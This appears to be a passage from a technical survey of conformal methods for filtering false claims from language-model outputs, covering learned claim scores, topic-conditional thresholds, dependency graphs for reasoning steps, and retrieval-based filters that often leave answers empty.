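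*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) extends learned scores to mathematical reasoning, where one claim may depend on another. The scorer is a logistic regression on several features of each claim. Compared with frequency scoring, it kept up to 141% more claims on MATH and up to 61% more on FELM, a benchmark that also covers science and world knowledge. Training replaces the filter's abrupt steps with smooth approximations, but the final filter uses the original steps, so the guarantee still holds.

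### Results on medical questions and biographies

Cherian and colleagues ran their main test on MedLFQA, which combines five sets of medical questions, after removing some prompts unrelated to health. They drew 100 random splits, each with 2,354 calibration answers and 500 test answers.

| Filter | Promised chance of no false claim | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency score, fixed error rate | 90% | 24% on average |
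| Learned score, fixed error rate | 90% | 39% on average |
| Learned score, varying error rate | 50–85% | at least 70% in most answers |

The learned score raised retention by 15 percentage points at the same error rate, but the filter still removed three claims in five. Keeping most of the text meant no longer guaranteeing the 90% level for every answer.

Cherian and colleagues divided the promised probabilities into seven bands, from 50–55% to 80–85%, and on average the share of error-free answers in each band was close to the promise. A single user would see more variation. If the calibration answers were spread evenly, each band would have about 336, and the true rate in a band would typically differ from the promise by two or three percentage points. Splitting each band by the five question sets would leave about 67 answers per group, and the typical error would grow to about six points.

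Cherian and colleagues found that a single threshold left substantially more errors in biographies of people who probably appear less often in the model's training data. Noh and colleagues measured how well the conditional threshold corrects this. With an 80% target, 79% of texts about the least-viewed people and 81% of texts about the most-viewed were error-free under the conditional threshold, compared with 74% and 85% under a single threshold. Retention was 19% with the conditional threshold and 2% with the single one.

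The amount of text kept depends heavily on the set-up. With a 90% target on MedLFQA, Noh and colleagues report 2% retention for the single-threshold filter and 31% for the method of Cherian and colleagues. The original experiments had 24% and 39%, respectively. The two groups probably computed the claim scores differently.

Noh and colleagues report a result that is hard to reconcile with the theory. On ExpertQA, a set of questions from several expert fields, about 85% of the texts produced by Cherian and colleagues' method were error-free, whether the target was 80%, 90% or 95%. A working filter can always delete more to reach a higher target, so the cause is more likely the scores or the implementation than the theorem.

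### Guarantees for more topics

Cherian and colleagues' experiments used biographies from five non-overlapping groups. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, studied the harder case in which one person belongs to many groups at once. They derived attributes such as sex from each biography and found that a guarantee that held across the whole dataset failed within some of the groups defined by these attributes.

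They tried two kinds of correction. One adds group membership to a quantile regression, as above. The other starts with a single threshold, finds the group with the largest error relative to the target, weighted by group size, and recalibrates the threshold for that group. It repeats this with the next-worst group until results on the calibration set stop improving. Using group information consistently brought the error rates within groups closer to the target while keeping the overall rate close to it.

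Rubashevskii and colleagues don't use group labels. They turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a small neural network to predict a suitable threshold from it. They divide the claim scores by this prediction to put easy and hard prompts on a common scale, then apply ordinary split conformal prediction to the scaled scores. The overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts poorly, but the improvement within topics depends on its accuracy.

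The experiment used 300 generated texts on each of eight topics, with a target of 80% error-free texts. With one threshold for all topics, the share of error-free texts from Mistral 7B ranged from 73% for landmarks to 86% for inventions. For Gemma 3 12B, it ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for movies. The table gives the distance from the target, in percentage points, and the share of claims removed, both averaged over the eight topics.

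| Filter | Distance, Mistral | Distance, Gemma | Removed, Mistral | Removed, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 3.60 | 6.45 | 84% | 83% |
| Threshold predicted from the prompt | 0.87 | 0.85 | 84% | 82% |
| Separate threshold for each topic | 0.33 | 0.50 | 84% | 82% |
| Cherian and colleagues, with topic labels | 1.63 | 2.12 | 86% | 89% |

Predicting the threshold from the prompt removed most of the unfairness between topics, but each topic's results varied more between random splits. The difference from using a single threshold matters more at strict targets. With a 95% target, the single threshold left errors in 9.4% of Mistral's landmark texts, nearly twice the permitted 5%, while the predicted threshold left errors in 5.3%.

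Even the best of these filters removed more than four-fifths of the claims. The predicted threshold deleted about 82% of Mistral's correct claims, almost the same share as the single threshold. Treating topics equally mostly moved deletions from one topic to another.

In this comparison, the method of Cherian and colleagues removed more text than the single threshold did, although its learned score had helped keep more text in their own tests. Rubashevskii and colleagues suggest that enforcing the target in every predefined group makes the thresholds too strict when data are limited. This would also explain why the method's texts were error-free more often than required.

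### What readers get in exchange

Noh and colleagues object to varying the error rate at all. They argue that in medicine or law, a filter should keep errors below a fixed, low rate, and that one that raises the rate to keep more text is hard to deploy. For comparison, they set Cherian and colleagues' method to retain as much of each biography as their own filter did on average. Cherian and colleagues' method kept 26% of the claims and produced error-free texts 72% of the time. Noh and colleagues' filter kept 28% and met its fixed target of 90% error-free texts.

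The 72% does not show that the guarantee failed, because the method had set higher error rates for these biographies. The comparison also reflects claim scores as much as error rates, because Noh and colleagues combined the judgements of three large language models to score claims. But it shows that better scores can sometimes preserve as much text as a weaker guarantee would, without the extra errors.

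One advantage of varying the error rate over using a single threshold is that calibrated probabilities would at least show readers that the guarantee is weaker for hard questions. A single-threshold filter with an 80% target that delivers 74% for obscure people already gives a weaker guarantee for those answers, but readers don't know it.

These experiments measured texts and labels, so they don't show whether readers would act on the disclosure. The shingles answer at 63% looks almost the same as GPT-3.5-Turbo's original, so nearly all the protection comes from the number printed beside it. More than a third of answers with that number contain a false claim. Someone who copies the text without the number, or takes "63%" to mean that most of the claims are fine, is protected about as well as they would be with no filter.

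The 70% retention goal is also a questionable way to allocate errors, because it lowers the promised probability most where the model is least reliable, even if each extra claim kept there adds a lot of risk. An operator who wants to keep the most text for a given number of faulty answers would relax the filter where that saves the most claims per added error, which may not be on the hardest questions. The operator could also set a floor for the promised probability of, say, 80%. On MedLFQA, where the promises ranged from 50% to 85%, this floor would raise every promise below 80%, and those answers would lose more of their text.

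## Deleting steps from a chain of reasoning

The filters described so far treat an answer as a list of separate facts. In a proof, each step relies on earlier ones. Take a four-step proof that the square of an odd number n leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4:

1. An odd number is one more than an even number.
2. So n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
3. Then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 4(k² + k) + 1.
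4. So n² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.

Suppose a filter deletes step 2 because its claim score is low. None of the remaining steps is false, so the filter has met its guarantee. But step 3 uses a number k that is no longer defined, and step 4 depends on step 3, so neither step follows from the remaining text.

Maxon Rubin-Toles, Maya Gambhir and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and IBM Research address this problem in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*. When their filter deletes a step, it also deletes every step that depends on it.

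### Coherent factuality

Rubin-Toles and colleagues call an ordered list of claims coherently factual if each claim is deducible from the claims before it, the question, and the ground truth. The ground truth is whatever the checker accepts without argument, such as the contents of a mathematics textbook. It can change with the question, since one may normally assume that √2 is irrational, but not when asked to prove it.

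When claims are judged separately, each one only needs support from the ground truth. Steps 1, 3 and 4 pass that test, but they are not coherently factual. Steps 1 and 2 alone are coherently factual, because any opening part of a sound argument is itself sound. Coherent factuality is strictly harder to achieve, and coherently factual steps always pass the first test too, because anything deducible from true premises is true.

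It also excludes steps that are valid in themselves but start from a wrong premise. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls these accumulation errors. If step 2 had been n = 2k, step 3 might have been n² = 4k², which follows correctly from it. A filter can't rescue step 3 by deleting step 2, because step 3 would then have no support.

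Rubin-Toles and colleagues leave "deducible" undefined. A step that is obvious to a mathematician may need three more lines for a schoolchild, so the guarantee depends on what the checker considers a sufficient argument. The definition also doesn't require relevance, so a list of sound deductions that never addresses the question would pass, though the models in the experiments consistently tried to answer.

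### The dependency graph

The filter needs a graph of the solution to determine which steps to delete together. Each claim is a node, and an arrow runs from each premise to each claim that relies on it. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it relies on, directly or through other claims. In the example, the arrows run 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, so steps 1, 2 and 3 are the ancestors of step 4.

Graphs can also branch. One MATH problem asks for p + q, and GPT-4 finds p and q in largely separate calculations. A doubtful step in one calculation doesn't have to affect the other, although the final sum depends on both.

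GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, writes the graph as a grid of zeros and ones that records which claims rely on which. Its instructions are to mark a dependence even when the reasoning is wrong, so that deleting a false claim also removes the claims that rely on it. The approach works only for text in which claims follow logically from earlier ones. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies from FActScore, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops.

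### Choosing which steps to keep

The filter builds a short list of candidate texts for each solution:

1. Give each claim a frequency score, based on five new answers.
2. For each possible threshold, keep the claims that score at least that much.
3. Delete any remaining claim that has lost an ancestor.

A solution with m claims has at most m + 1 candidates, including the empty text. Suppose the four steps of the proof score 5, 2, 4 and 3. Step 2 might score low because most of the new answers rely on it without stating it.

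| Threshold | Steps that pass | Candidate text |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

At a threshold of 3, plain deletion would return the broken proof. The graph filter returns only step 1, or the whole proof if the threshold drops to 2.

A low score for one early step can therefore cause many later steps to be deleted. To reduce this, Rubin-Toles and colleagues also test a score that averages a claim's own score with the median score of its descendants, the claims that rely on it. A model that repeatedly produces the later steps has probably relied on the earlier one. Steps 3 and 4 have a median score of 3.5, so step 2's score rises from 2 to 2.75.

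Calibration works as it does for plain deletion, except that people judge candidate texts instead of single claims. A calibration solution's safe threshold is now the highest threshold at which its candidate is not coherently factual. These safe thresholds determine the cut-off as before, and a new solution gets its largest candidate from a threshold above the cut-off. (The paper scores risk instead of reliability, which reverses the order but gives the same result.)

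### What the guarantee requires of the graph

The ideal graph would also show which claims follow from the ground truth, so the filter could keep those claims without any calibration. Rubin-Toles and colleagues ask for a weaker graph, which they call an approximate deducibility graph. It must meet two conditions for any set of claims that contains all of its members' ancestors. If the set is coherently factual in some order, it must be so in every order that respects the arrows. If it is not coherently factual in any order, adding more claims must not make it so.

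Extra arrows are allowed, though they can cause unnecessary deletions. Missing arrows can break the second condition. For example, without the arrow from step 2 to step 3, the set of steps 1, 3 and 4 would seem complete. That set is unsound, but adding step 2 makes it sound.

Whether a bad graph invalidates the guarantee depends on how people label the calibration data. If they read each candidate text and judge whether the argument holds, the chance of a coherently factual output is at least 1 − α however bad the graphs are. When the checkers notice that a step has no support, the safe threshold rises and the filter deletes more. The proof needs only exchangeability, so the same procedure must generate the graphs for calibration and new questions. Valid graphs matter only for the upper bound of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). That bound also assumes that every original solution contains an error, though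 it holds approximately if the base error rate is above α.

To produce labels that work for any scoring rule, a checker might have to read and judge every subset of the claims, and a solution with 12 claims has 4,096 subsets. Fixing the scoring rule first would reduce this to at most 13 candidates. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also try a method that needs only 12 judgements, in which the checker judges each claim once, asking whether it would be true if its ancestors in the graph were true. This method relies on the graph being correct. If the arrow from step 2 to step 3 is missing, a checker could approve step 3 without noticing the gap, and calibration would then be too lenient.

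On MATH, thresholds set with the cheaper labels still met their targets when people judged the filtered texts directly. On FELM, Rubin-Toles and colleagues had only the cheaper labels and found slight miscalibration, which they think may come from errors in the graphs.

They checked ten of GPT-4o's graphs by hand, and all ten met the definition. Each needed 1.8 changes on average to become an ideal graph. Only four of the ten graphs drawn by Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, met the definition, and some contained loops. Ten graphs are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate for GPT-4o, which struggled with longer solutions.

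Mukherjee and colleagues ran a larger test of the same skill. On MATH solutions, GPT-4o found 90% of the premises that each step needed, and 69% of the premises it named were correct. Llama-3.1-70B found 97%, with about the same precision. Llama may have done better here because it named the premises of one step at a time, whereas Rubin-Toles and colleagues asked for the whole grid. If a model missed one premise in ten and the misses were independent, it would find every link in a seven-link solution less than half the time. Some misses are harmless, though, because the missed premise can still be an ancestor of the step by another route.

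One could avoid drawing a graph by assuming that each step depends on all the steps before it. The filter would then cut the solution off at the first doubtful step. Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that this kept fewer claims on MATH at most target levels, but did better on FELM. For simple problems, the assumption is often accurate. Wang, Shi and colleagues (*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, 2026) examined 50 solutions to grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset and found that 45 were chains with no branches.

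### How much of each solution survives

Rubin-Toles and colleagues reused the GPT-4 solutions to MATH problems from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment. Before filtering, 28% of the solutions contained an error. The graph filter kept nearly 90% of the claims when 85% of its outputs were coherently factual, and close to 80% when 90% were. With the descendant-weighted score, it kept at least 40% even at the strictest levels. Plain deletion, under its looser standard, had kept about 90% of the claims on MATH.

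Plain deletion fell short of its targets on MATH and missed every target on FELM when checkers applied the coherent standard. A simple repair is to run plain deletion first and then remove any remaining claims whose premises were deleted. This produces sound arguments, but it deletes more than the user's target requires.

Hittesdorf and colleagues later reran the graph filter on 202 MATH problems solved by GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, and on 710 FELM problems. They also tried their learned score, described in the previous section. The table gives the approximate share of claims kept.

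| Solutions and score | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-4, graph filter | 80% | at least 40% |
| MATH, GPT-5-mini, frequency score | 46% | 20% |
| MATH, GPT-5-mini, learned score | 82% | 32% |
| FELM, frequency score | 69% | 42% |
| FELM, learned score | 71% | 46% |

At the 90% target, filtering by the frequency score kept fewer than half of GPT-5-mini's claims, although 81% of its solutions were entirely correct before filtering. To get from 81% to 90%, the filter has to remove the false steps from about half of the faulty solutions. If those false steps score as highly as true ones, a threshold high enough to remove them also removes many true steps across all solutions.

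Two cases from the paper show how this can happen. In one, all 12 claims were correct, but the solution used Vieta's formulas, a shortcut for finding the sum of an equation's roots. The model rarely chose this shortcut again, so key steps scored zero and the filter deleted everything. In the other, a false claim appeared in all five new answers, and the filter kept the whole faulty solution. The learned score kept nine of the 12 correct claims in the first case and rejected the faulty solution in the second. On MATH, it relied more on a claim's position and its connections in the graph than on frequency.

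### Sound arguments without an answer

Coherent text should be easier to check. Rubin-Toles and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether filtered GPT-4 solutions contained errors, using cases where the two filters gave different texts. GPT-4o raised a false alarm on 17% of the graph filter's outputs and missed an error in 2%. For plain deletion, the figures were 32% and 5%. They have not tested this with human readers.

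In one of their examples, the task is to find the smallest x at which √((x − 3)² − (x − 8)²) is defined. Plain deletion keeps the correct answer, 11/2, but removes the line that leads to it, (2x − 11)(5) ≥ 0. The graph filter leaves a sound argument that includes this line but stops one step before the answer.

The filter often deletes the final answer, because the answer usually depends on the most earlier steps and is removed if any one of them is. At a 90% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with plain deletion, so about 58% of questions got a sound solution that included its answer. GPT-4's original solutions were free of errors 72% of the time, and most of those presumably reached the answer. The filter made errors rarer, but it probably also reduced the number of complete, correct solutions.

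To test whether the model could finish the argument itself, Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave GPT the question again with the filtered solution as a starting point. With text filtered at a 95% target, the error rate of the completed solutions was 10% for the graph filter and 26% for plain deletion, compared with 28% originally. The filter's guarantee does not cover the completed solutions, because they are new text.

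Smaller models did much worse in a similar test by Wang and colleagues. They filtered GSM8K solutions at an 80% target and had three models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters continue from the remaining steps. Between 39% and 76% of previously correct answers became wrong. Small models may be unable to rebuild steps that GPT can easily supply.

Wang and colleagues propose checking the solution as the model writes it. Their score for a partial solution includes a penalty for each step, large enough that the score never falls as the solution grows, and generation stops when the score crosses a calibrated threshold. At a 90% target, this kept only 35% of the steps on MATH and 27% on GSM8K. But the model can rewrite the step that caused the stop and continue. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, this made 16% of correct answers wrong and corrected 43% of wrong answers. When the model continued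 from a filtered solution instead, the figures were 70% and 12%. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) draws complete solutions instead of repairing damaged ones.

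## Empty answers when claims are checked against retrieved documents

One can often check a factual claim by looking it up, whereas checking a mathematical step takes reasoning. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds documents related to the question, and the language model writes its answer from them. The answer can still contain errors, because the model may misread a document, combine two wrongly or add something from memory. But a filter can compare each claim with the documents, which should improve the claim scores and so let the filter keep more text. The first results were very encouraging, but in later experiments, strict targets still left many questions with no answer text.

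### Scoring claims by their documents

Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, keep Mohri and Hashimoto's calibration and replace the claim score. Their method, Conformal-RAG, turns the question x, the claim c and each retrieved document d into embeddings. It compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two of them point in the same direction. The relevance score of a claim is

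R(c) = max over d of sim(x, d) · sim(c, d),

or 0 if all the products are negative. A claim scores well only if a single document resembles both the claim and the question. Suppose one document has a similarity of 0.7 to the question and 0.8 to the claim, which gives 0.56. Another matches the claim almost perfectly, at 0.95, but has a similarity of only 0.3 to the question, which gives 0.285. The claim's score is then 0.56. Calculating it takes no further calls to the language model, whereas frequency scoring needs five extra answers and five comparisons.

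The score measures relevance, which is only loosely related to truth. One answer to a question about how soon one can take Tylenol after a cocktail said that there is no exact waiting time for the body to process alcohol. This is true, but the filter deleted it because it scored 0.231, below the threshold of 0.257 for a 75% target. The filter kept a claim about the British health service's advice on alcohol and Tylenol, which scored 0.472. Feng and colleagues count such deletions as an advantage because the deleted material is less helpful. But false claims can also be highly relevant. A biography with the wrong birth year probably resembles its source about as closely as one with the right year.

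With an 85% target on FActScore biographies, Feng and colleagues found that Conformal-RAG removed only 8.9% of GPT-4o's claims, while a filter based on the model's own confidence removed 86.8%. A filter can meet the target while removing so few claims only if most answers are already sound. If 84% of answers are free of errors before filtering, for example, the filter has little to remove to reach 85%. When Feng and colleagues lowered the target far enough, essentially all the claims survived on many of their datasets, because a model with documents to work from had made few false ones. The filter has to remove many more claims when the target is well above what the unfiltered answers achieve.

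### Measures that notice an empty answer

Yi Chen, Daiwei Chen and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied the problem of empty answers in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, published in March 2026. Success is usually measured as the share of answers in which every surviving claim is true, so an empty answer counts as a success. The paper adds four measures that reveal when answers have been emptied.

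In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 80 of the answers contain enough correct information to answer the question before filtering. After filtering, 60 answers are empty and 40 have some text. Of those 40, 34 are free of errors and 24 still contain enough to answer the question.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usual factuality | (60 + 34) / 100 | 94% |
| Non-empty rate | 40 / 100 | 40% |
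| Factuality among non-empty answers | 34 / 40 | 85% |
| Sufficient correctness | 24 / 100 | 24% |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | 24 / 80 | 30% |

The non-empty rate shows how much of the 94% comes from empty answers. Factuality among non-empty answers is closer to what a reader cares about, since it is the chance that an answer they see contains no false claim. Here it falls well short of the 90% target, which the filter meets only when empty answers are counted.

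A non-empty answer can also be true but useless, as when someone asks where Lincoln was born and the filter leaves only the statement that he was a president. Sufficient correctness detects such cases because it measures whether the answer contains enough correct information, judged against the reference text, to work out what the user wanted to know. It also works for biographies and other requests that have no single right answer. An answer can pass despite containing a false claim, so one has to read this measure alongside factuality.

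Low sufficient correctness could be due to the model rather than the filter, because a filter can't restore information that the model never gave. Conditional sufficient correctness separates the two causes by taking only the questions that the unfiltered answer addressed adequately and measuring how many are still addressed adequately after filtering. In the example, the filter made 56 of 80 adequate answers inadequate.

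Chen and colleagues report that the conditional measure always matched or exceeded the plain one. This must be so because both measures start with the number of adequate filtered answers, but the plain one divides it by the number of questions and the conditional one by the number of adequate original answers, which can't be larger. The gap was wider on MATH and Natural Questions than on biographies, which means that more of the original answers on those two datasets were inadequate.

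### How well small models score claims

The experiments used 601 biographies from FActScore, 1,050 problems from MATH and 1,000 queries from Natural Questions. Each came with a reference text. For biographies this was the person's Wikipedia page, and for search queries it was a passage that human annotators had marked as containing the answer. For MATH, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote out the definitions and theorems that each problem required. The researchers thus assumed that retrieval never fails, which should make filtering easier than it would be in practice.

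The tests covered 13 open models from four families, with between 135 million and 117 billion parameters. Giving a model the reference text consistently improved its answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that was given the Wikipedia page did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on biographies of less well-known people.

Filtering those answers was harder. On biographies, power (the share of true claims kept) was low at strict targets with every scoring method they tried. One group of methods asks a language model to rate each claim. Chen and colleagues varied the prompt and found that

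- letting the rater see the reference text increased power, and at strict targets it also left fewer answers empty;
- ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 worked better than yes or no;
- averaging five ratings helped;
- asking the rater to reason step by step, or to highlight its evidence, had no consistent benefit.

As rater size increased, performance improved among the Llama models, showed no pattern among the SmolLM2 models and got worse among the Qwen3 models. With a 95% target, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, preserved adequate answers as well as the one with 32 billion.

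The other group of methods uses entailment models, small classifiers that only judge whether one text follows from another. The most successful method compared the claim with the whole reference text. The others compared it with each sentence and combined the results, by averaging them or by rejecting a claim that any sentence contradicted. On biographies, the whole-text score matched or beat the language models' ratings. On MATH, the language models' ratings kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty, perhaps because a correct calculation does not have to resemble anything in a list of theorems.

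An earlier comparison, *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality*, generally favoured ratings from a language model that could see the reference text, but entailment scores let through the fewest false claims when the researchers deliberately inserted some. The best scoring method seems to depend on the material.

Entailment models need less computation than language models. Chen and colleagues say the difference is more than a hundredfold, but their own estimates for processing 2,000 tokens (word fragments) imply less. DeBERTa, the whole-document model, needs about 4.9 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, while gpt-oss-20b needs 1.44 × 10¹³ (29 times as many) and Qwen3-8B needs 3.28 × 10¹³ (67 times as many). Averaging five ratings per claim could multiply the language models' computation by up to five and bring both ratios above 100, which may be what the researchers had in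 mind.

All these results depend on GPT-5-nano's labels. Its instructions were to mark a claim as false if the reference text did not support it, even if the claim might be true, and to treat doubtful cases as false. To check the labels, two graduate students independently judged 200 claims from the biographies. GPT-5-nano agreed with one of them on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. The model was therefore about as good a checker as either student, but that is a low standard, because two people who each marked a random 80% of the claims as true would agree 68% of the time. A threshold calibrated on one student's labels might have been quite different from one calibrated on the other's.

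### Changed models and inserted errors

Chen and colleagues next broke the exchangeability assumption on purpose. They calibrated filters for three small open models either on the same model's answers to 50 questions or on the GPT-4 claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled by hand.

With GPT-4's claims, the share of error-free answers often fell below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop on MATH was large. Filtering with some entailment scores still met the targets when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but only by deleting far more true claims. These scores did worse when Llama-3.2-3B wrote the answers, so they were not reliably robust.

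Besides using different models, the two setups differed in how answers were produced and checked. GPT-4 had answered from memory, and people had checked its claims with Google, whereas the open models had reference texts and GPT-5-nano checked their claims against those texts. We can't tell how much of the failure came from each difference. The practical lesson still holds, because an operator who upgrades a system will often change several parts at once. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers must collect calibration data with the same generator and scorer they intend to deploy. By that standard, developers need new labels whenever they switch to a new model.

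Another test used the same model but added errors. GPT-5-nano rewrote true claims as plausible false ones, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The researchers used a second prompt to check whether a language model might plausibly have made each mistake, and GPT-5-nano rewrote the claim until it passed. They then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with these false ones and left the calibration answers unchanged.

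If replacements are independent, an answer with ten true claims has a 65% chance of containing an inserted error at the lowest replacement rate, 10%, and a 94% chance at 25%. The filter has to catch all of these errors, and it missed many of them. On biographies, factuality dropped sharply as the share of replaced claims increased. On MATH, it dropped sharply even at 10%, because changing a single number can turn a correct step into a convincing false one. Choosing a stricter target restored some of the lost factuality but greatly reduced power.

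Real errors are unlikely to be this hard to spot or to become this common so suddenly, so the test shows how the filter fails under harsh conditions but doesn't measure how often it would fail in use. Even with the reference text available, the scores could not reliably separate true claims from well-made false ones.

An operator could prepare for such errors by putting some in the calibration set, but would need a good estimate of how many to expect. Chen and colleagues fixed the replacement rate in the test answers at 25% and tried three rates in the calibration answers. At 10%, factuality stayed far below the target. At 25%, it returned to roughly the target, and at 50% the filter was stricter than necessary.

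Matching the rates also left many more answers empty, because a threshold strict enough to remove convincing false claims removes most of the true ones too. The non-empty rate fell most on MATH.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues take another approach to changing conditions in *CoFact*. Their method continually estimates how new prompts differ from the calibration prompts and reweights the calibration examples to match. They prove an upper bound on the gap between the actual error rate and the target, and the bound shrinks towards zero as the system sees more rounds and more calibration data. They report that the method outperformed existing ones on three datasets, including one built from real users' prompts. It should help when users start asking about different things, but probably not against the inserted errors, because there the questions stayed the same and only the answers got worse.

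### When the system has to find the documents

A deployed system has to search for its documents and may find the wrong ones. Muhammad Aimal Rehman and Chi-Kuang Yeh of Georgia State University included this search step in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, published in September 2026. "Multi-hop" means the system searches repeatedly, using what it has found to decide what to look for next. To find out where a film's director was born, it might first find the director's name and then search for a biography.

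The system searched up to three times per question. Each search returned at most ten documents, and the language model used up to five of them to write a new query. Searching stopped early if a round produced nothing new. The model then answered from all the documents, and the filter used Conformal-RAG's relevance score.

Rehman and Yeh tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents. They split each set of 60 answers 100 times, using 30 for calibration and 30 for testing each time. An answer counted as fully supported if the checker found support for every surviving claim.

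Before filtering, between 55.60% and 76.03% of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and dataset. With a 95% target, that share rose to between 95.80% and 97.20%, but filtering kept only 4.41% to 31.09% of the claims, and only 9.70% to 51.40% of the answers still had any text. The table shows how the non-empty answers changed as the target became stricter.

| Model and dataset | Non-empty, 80% target | Non-empty, 90% | Non-empty, 95% | Fully supported if non-empty, 80% target | Same, 90% | Same, 95% |
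|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HotpotQA | 89% | 61% | 22% | 79% | 87% | 91% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 93% | 67% | 32% | 80% | 84% | 93% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 81% | 63% | 51% | 78% | 85% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 80% | 52% | 11% | 77% | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 65% | 32% | 10% | 70% | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 93% | 78% | 48% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

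On TriviaQA, stricter filtering left fewer non-empty answers, but those were more reliable. At the other extreme, raising the target from 80% to 95% for GPT-4o-mini's answers to Natural Questions emptied most of the remaining answers, and the rest were hardly more reliable than before. With the 95% target, 96.43% of all answers counted as fully supported, but nearly all of these were empty, and only 71.72% of the non-empty answers were fully supported.

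Even 71.72% may be too high. It appears to be an average of the percentages from the separate splits, so a split with one non-empty answer counts as much as a split with six. On average, 2.9 of the 30 test answers per split had any text, and 1.1 contained an unsupported claim. Across all splits combined, only about 63% of the non-empty answers were fully supported.

Repeated searching does not seem to cause the empty answers. Rehman and Yeh also ran Llama on HotpotQA with a single search. At the 95% target, 21% of those answers were non-empty, compared with 22% for repeated searching. They caution against drawing general conclusions from this one comparison.

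The small calibration sets probably matter. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, k = ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the threshold is the largest of the 30 safe thresholds, and a single overrated claim can set it. The filter is also stricter than the user requested, because the expected success rate is 30/31, or 96.8%. The measured rates of 95.80–97.20% are close to this value, as they would be for any model or claim score.

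Repeating the split 100 times does not remove the problem, since all the splits reuse the same 60 answers. In about half of the splits, the highest-scoring unsupported claim lands in the calibration half and sets the threshold. In about another quarter, the second-highest sets it. The results at 95% therefore depend largely on two or three claims per dataset, and a different sample of 60 questions could have produced quite different non-empty rates.

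A larger calibration set would bring the success rate closer to 95% and keep some of the text that is now removed. At the 92.5% target, the expected success rate is 29/31, or 93.5%, and 21% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to Natural Questions were non-empty. At a true success rate of 95%, the share of non-empty answers would probably be between 10% and 21%, which is still low.

The labels are another weakness. The same model wrote the search queries and the answer, split the answer into claims, and judged whether the documents supported them. A model that misread a document while writing may misread it in the same way while checking. The judge also saw a reference answer, which should help it catch some of these mistakes, but Rehman and Yeh acknowledge that the labels still contain the model's errors. The two models therefore can't be compared directly, because GPT-4o-mini's lower figures on Natural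 Questions could mean that it wrote worse answers or judged them more strictly. Claims that the judge called irrelevant or unverifiable also counted as errors, so "unsupported" does not always mean false.

### A newer model and a looser target

Newer models still lose many answers. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, October 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B. This time the model acted as an agent, deciding after each search whether to search again or stop. Rehman and Yeh also changed the relevance score slightly. It now measures a document's similarity to the query that found it, so the director's biography no longer scores poorly for having little in common with a question about a film.

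The results for GPT-6 Luna are below, with the unfiltered answers for comparison.

| Dataset | Fully supported, unfiltered | Non-empty, 90% target | Fully supported if non-empty | Non-empty, 95% target | Fully supported if non-empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81% | 80% | 89% | 36% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 65% | 51% | 85% | 17% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 74% | 89% | 51% | 96% |

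The answers that survived filtering were more reliable than GPT-4o-mini's had been on the two harder datasets. But on Natural Questions, filtering reduced the share of questions that received a non-empty, fully supported answer from 65% to about 15%. Without filtering, however, the system could not show readers which answers were fully supported.

With an 80% target on TriviaQA, GPT-6 Luna kept 98% of its claims, because 85% of its answers were already fully supported. Raising the target to 95% left half of its answers empty. The revised relevance score had no clear effect. For Llama at the 95% target, 39% of answers on HotpotQA were non-empty, compared with 22% in the September experiment, and 21% on Natural Questions, compared with 32%. Rehman and Yeh did not design the two experiments for a direct comparison, and with 60 questions each, differences of this size are hard to interpret.

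Much of the deletion comes from requiring every remaining claim to be supported. *CiteGuard* (2026) instead limits the expected share of unsupported claims among those the filter keeps. It converts each claim's score into a p-value, which measures how surprising the score would be if the claim were unsupported. It then chooses which claims to keep using a standard procedure for testing many hypotheses at once. On Natural Questions and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the share of unsupported claims fell from 28–31% to below 10%, and the filter kept 86–92% of the supported ones.

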